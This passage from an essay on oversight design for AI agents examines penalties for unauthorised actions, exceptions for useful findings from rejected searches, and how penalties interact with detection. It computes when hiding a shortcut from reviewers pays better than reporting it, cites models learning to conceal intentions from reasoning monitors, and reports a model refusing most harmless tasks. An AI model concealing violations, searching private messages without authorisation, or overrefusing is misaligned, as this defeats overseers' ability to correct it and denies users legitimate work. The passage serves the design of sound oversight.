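The company that runs the agent gains from the agent's work, so it has something to lose. Suppose an unjustified action saves the company 1,000 dollars of staff time and reviewers catch half of such actions. If the company only has to give up the benefit when caught, it still gains 500 dollars on average. If it also loses its permission to let agents act first, and that suspension costs it 20,000 dollars, it loses 9,500 dollars on average. It would still lose money on average if reviewers caught only one unjustified action in 20.

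Somebody outside the company has to impose this penalty, such as a customer whose systems the agent works on, an insurer or a regulator. Head office can also impose it on a single team within a company. Reviewers who answer to the people facing suspension have a strong reason to approve doubtful actions, which lowers p. So the company is the easiest of the three to deter with money, but also the best able to avoid being caught.

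### When a rejected search finds something real

Suppose the private messages reveal that a contractor is selling customer records. The reviewer still rejects the search, because nobody had authorised the agent to read the messages and it had no good reason to think they would help. If the company discards what the agent learned, the contractor keeps selling the records and the customers suffer for a violation they had nothing to do with. Data protection law may also require the company to report the leak once it knows about it.

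FISA's exception for threats of death or serious injury addresses this kind of problem. The same exception would be too narrow for most companies, because a leak of customer records rarely threatens anyone's life.

But an exception for anything useful would be much too broad. Suppose one unauthorised search in five finds something useful. If the company keeps that result, it discards only the results of the other four searches, which were worthless anyway, so exclusion no longer deters unauthorised searches.

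A better exception would let the company protect people without rewarding the search. The company could use the messages to stop the contractor and warn customers, but not for any other purpose, such as disciplining an employee who had insulted the boss in one of them. The agent would get no credit for the task in training, and the team could still lose its emergency permission. Someone outside the team should approve each use and record the reason, since the team will be tempted to call every useful discovery a danger to customers.

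### Penalties that teach concealment

A penalty applies only to detected violations, so an agent can avoid it by behaving better or by hiding more of its violations. Researchers have found that a model trained against a monitor that reads its reasoning can learn to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving.

Suppose an agent has already taken a shortcut worth 10 points. If it reports the shortcut, it loses the 10 points and suffers no other penalty. If it hides it and reviewers catch 10% of hidden shortcuts, it keeps 9 points on average, minus a tenth of the penalty for hiding. Reporting scores better only if that penalty exceeds 90 points. If a log outside the agent's control raises detection to 50%, a penalty of just over 10 points is enough.

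Better detection is therefore safer than heavier penalties, and agents that report their own violations should lose only their gains. Developers should also keep some checks out of training. If a model has trained against every check, a clean result could mean either that it obeys the rules or that it has learned to pass the checks.

### Penalties that make agents too cautious

Heavy penalties can also stop an agent from acting in a real emergency. In the earlier example, waiting cost $100,000 if the leak was real and a mistaken isolation cost $25,000 on average, so the agent needed to be only 20% sure of a leak to act.

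Now suppose that training has taught it to treat each rejected action as costing a further F, and that reviewers reject every false alarm. It acts only when its estimated chance of a leak is above

(25,000 + F)/(125,000 + F)

| Added penalty | Confidence the agent needs | What it does when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | Isolates the server |
| 100,000 | 56% | Isolates the server |
| 200,000 | 69% | Waits |

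At 60%, isolating the server costs the company an expected 10,000, while waiting costs it an expected 60,000. The 200,000 penalty therefore costs the company an average of 50,000 each time it makes the agent wait. The company may not notice, because an agent that does nothing leaves no action to review.

Excessive caution is a problem in current models, though it can have other causes. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues gave it with no attack present. They suspect it associated the test environment with attacks.

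The penalty does much less damage if reviewers judge the agent's grounds for acting rather than the outcome. Suppose they reject only one in ten reasonable false alarms. At 60% confidence, the 200,000 penalty then adds 8,000 to the expected cost of acting, for a total of 18,000, and the agent isolates the server. Developers can also include real emergencies in training and penalise the agent for failing to act. If a missed leak carries the same extra 200,000 penalty, the agent will isolate the server at 60% confidence even if reviewers reject every false alarm.
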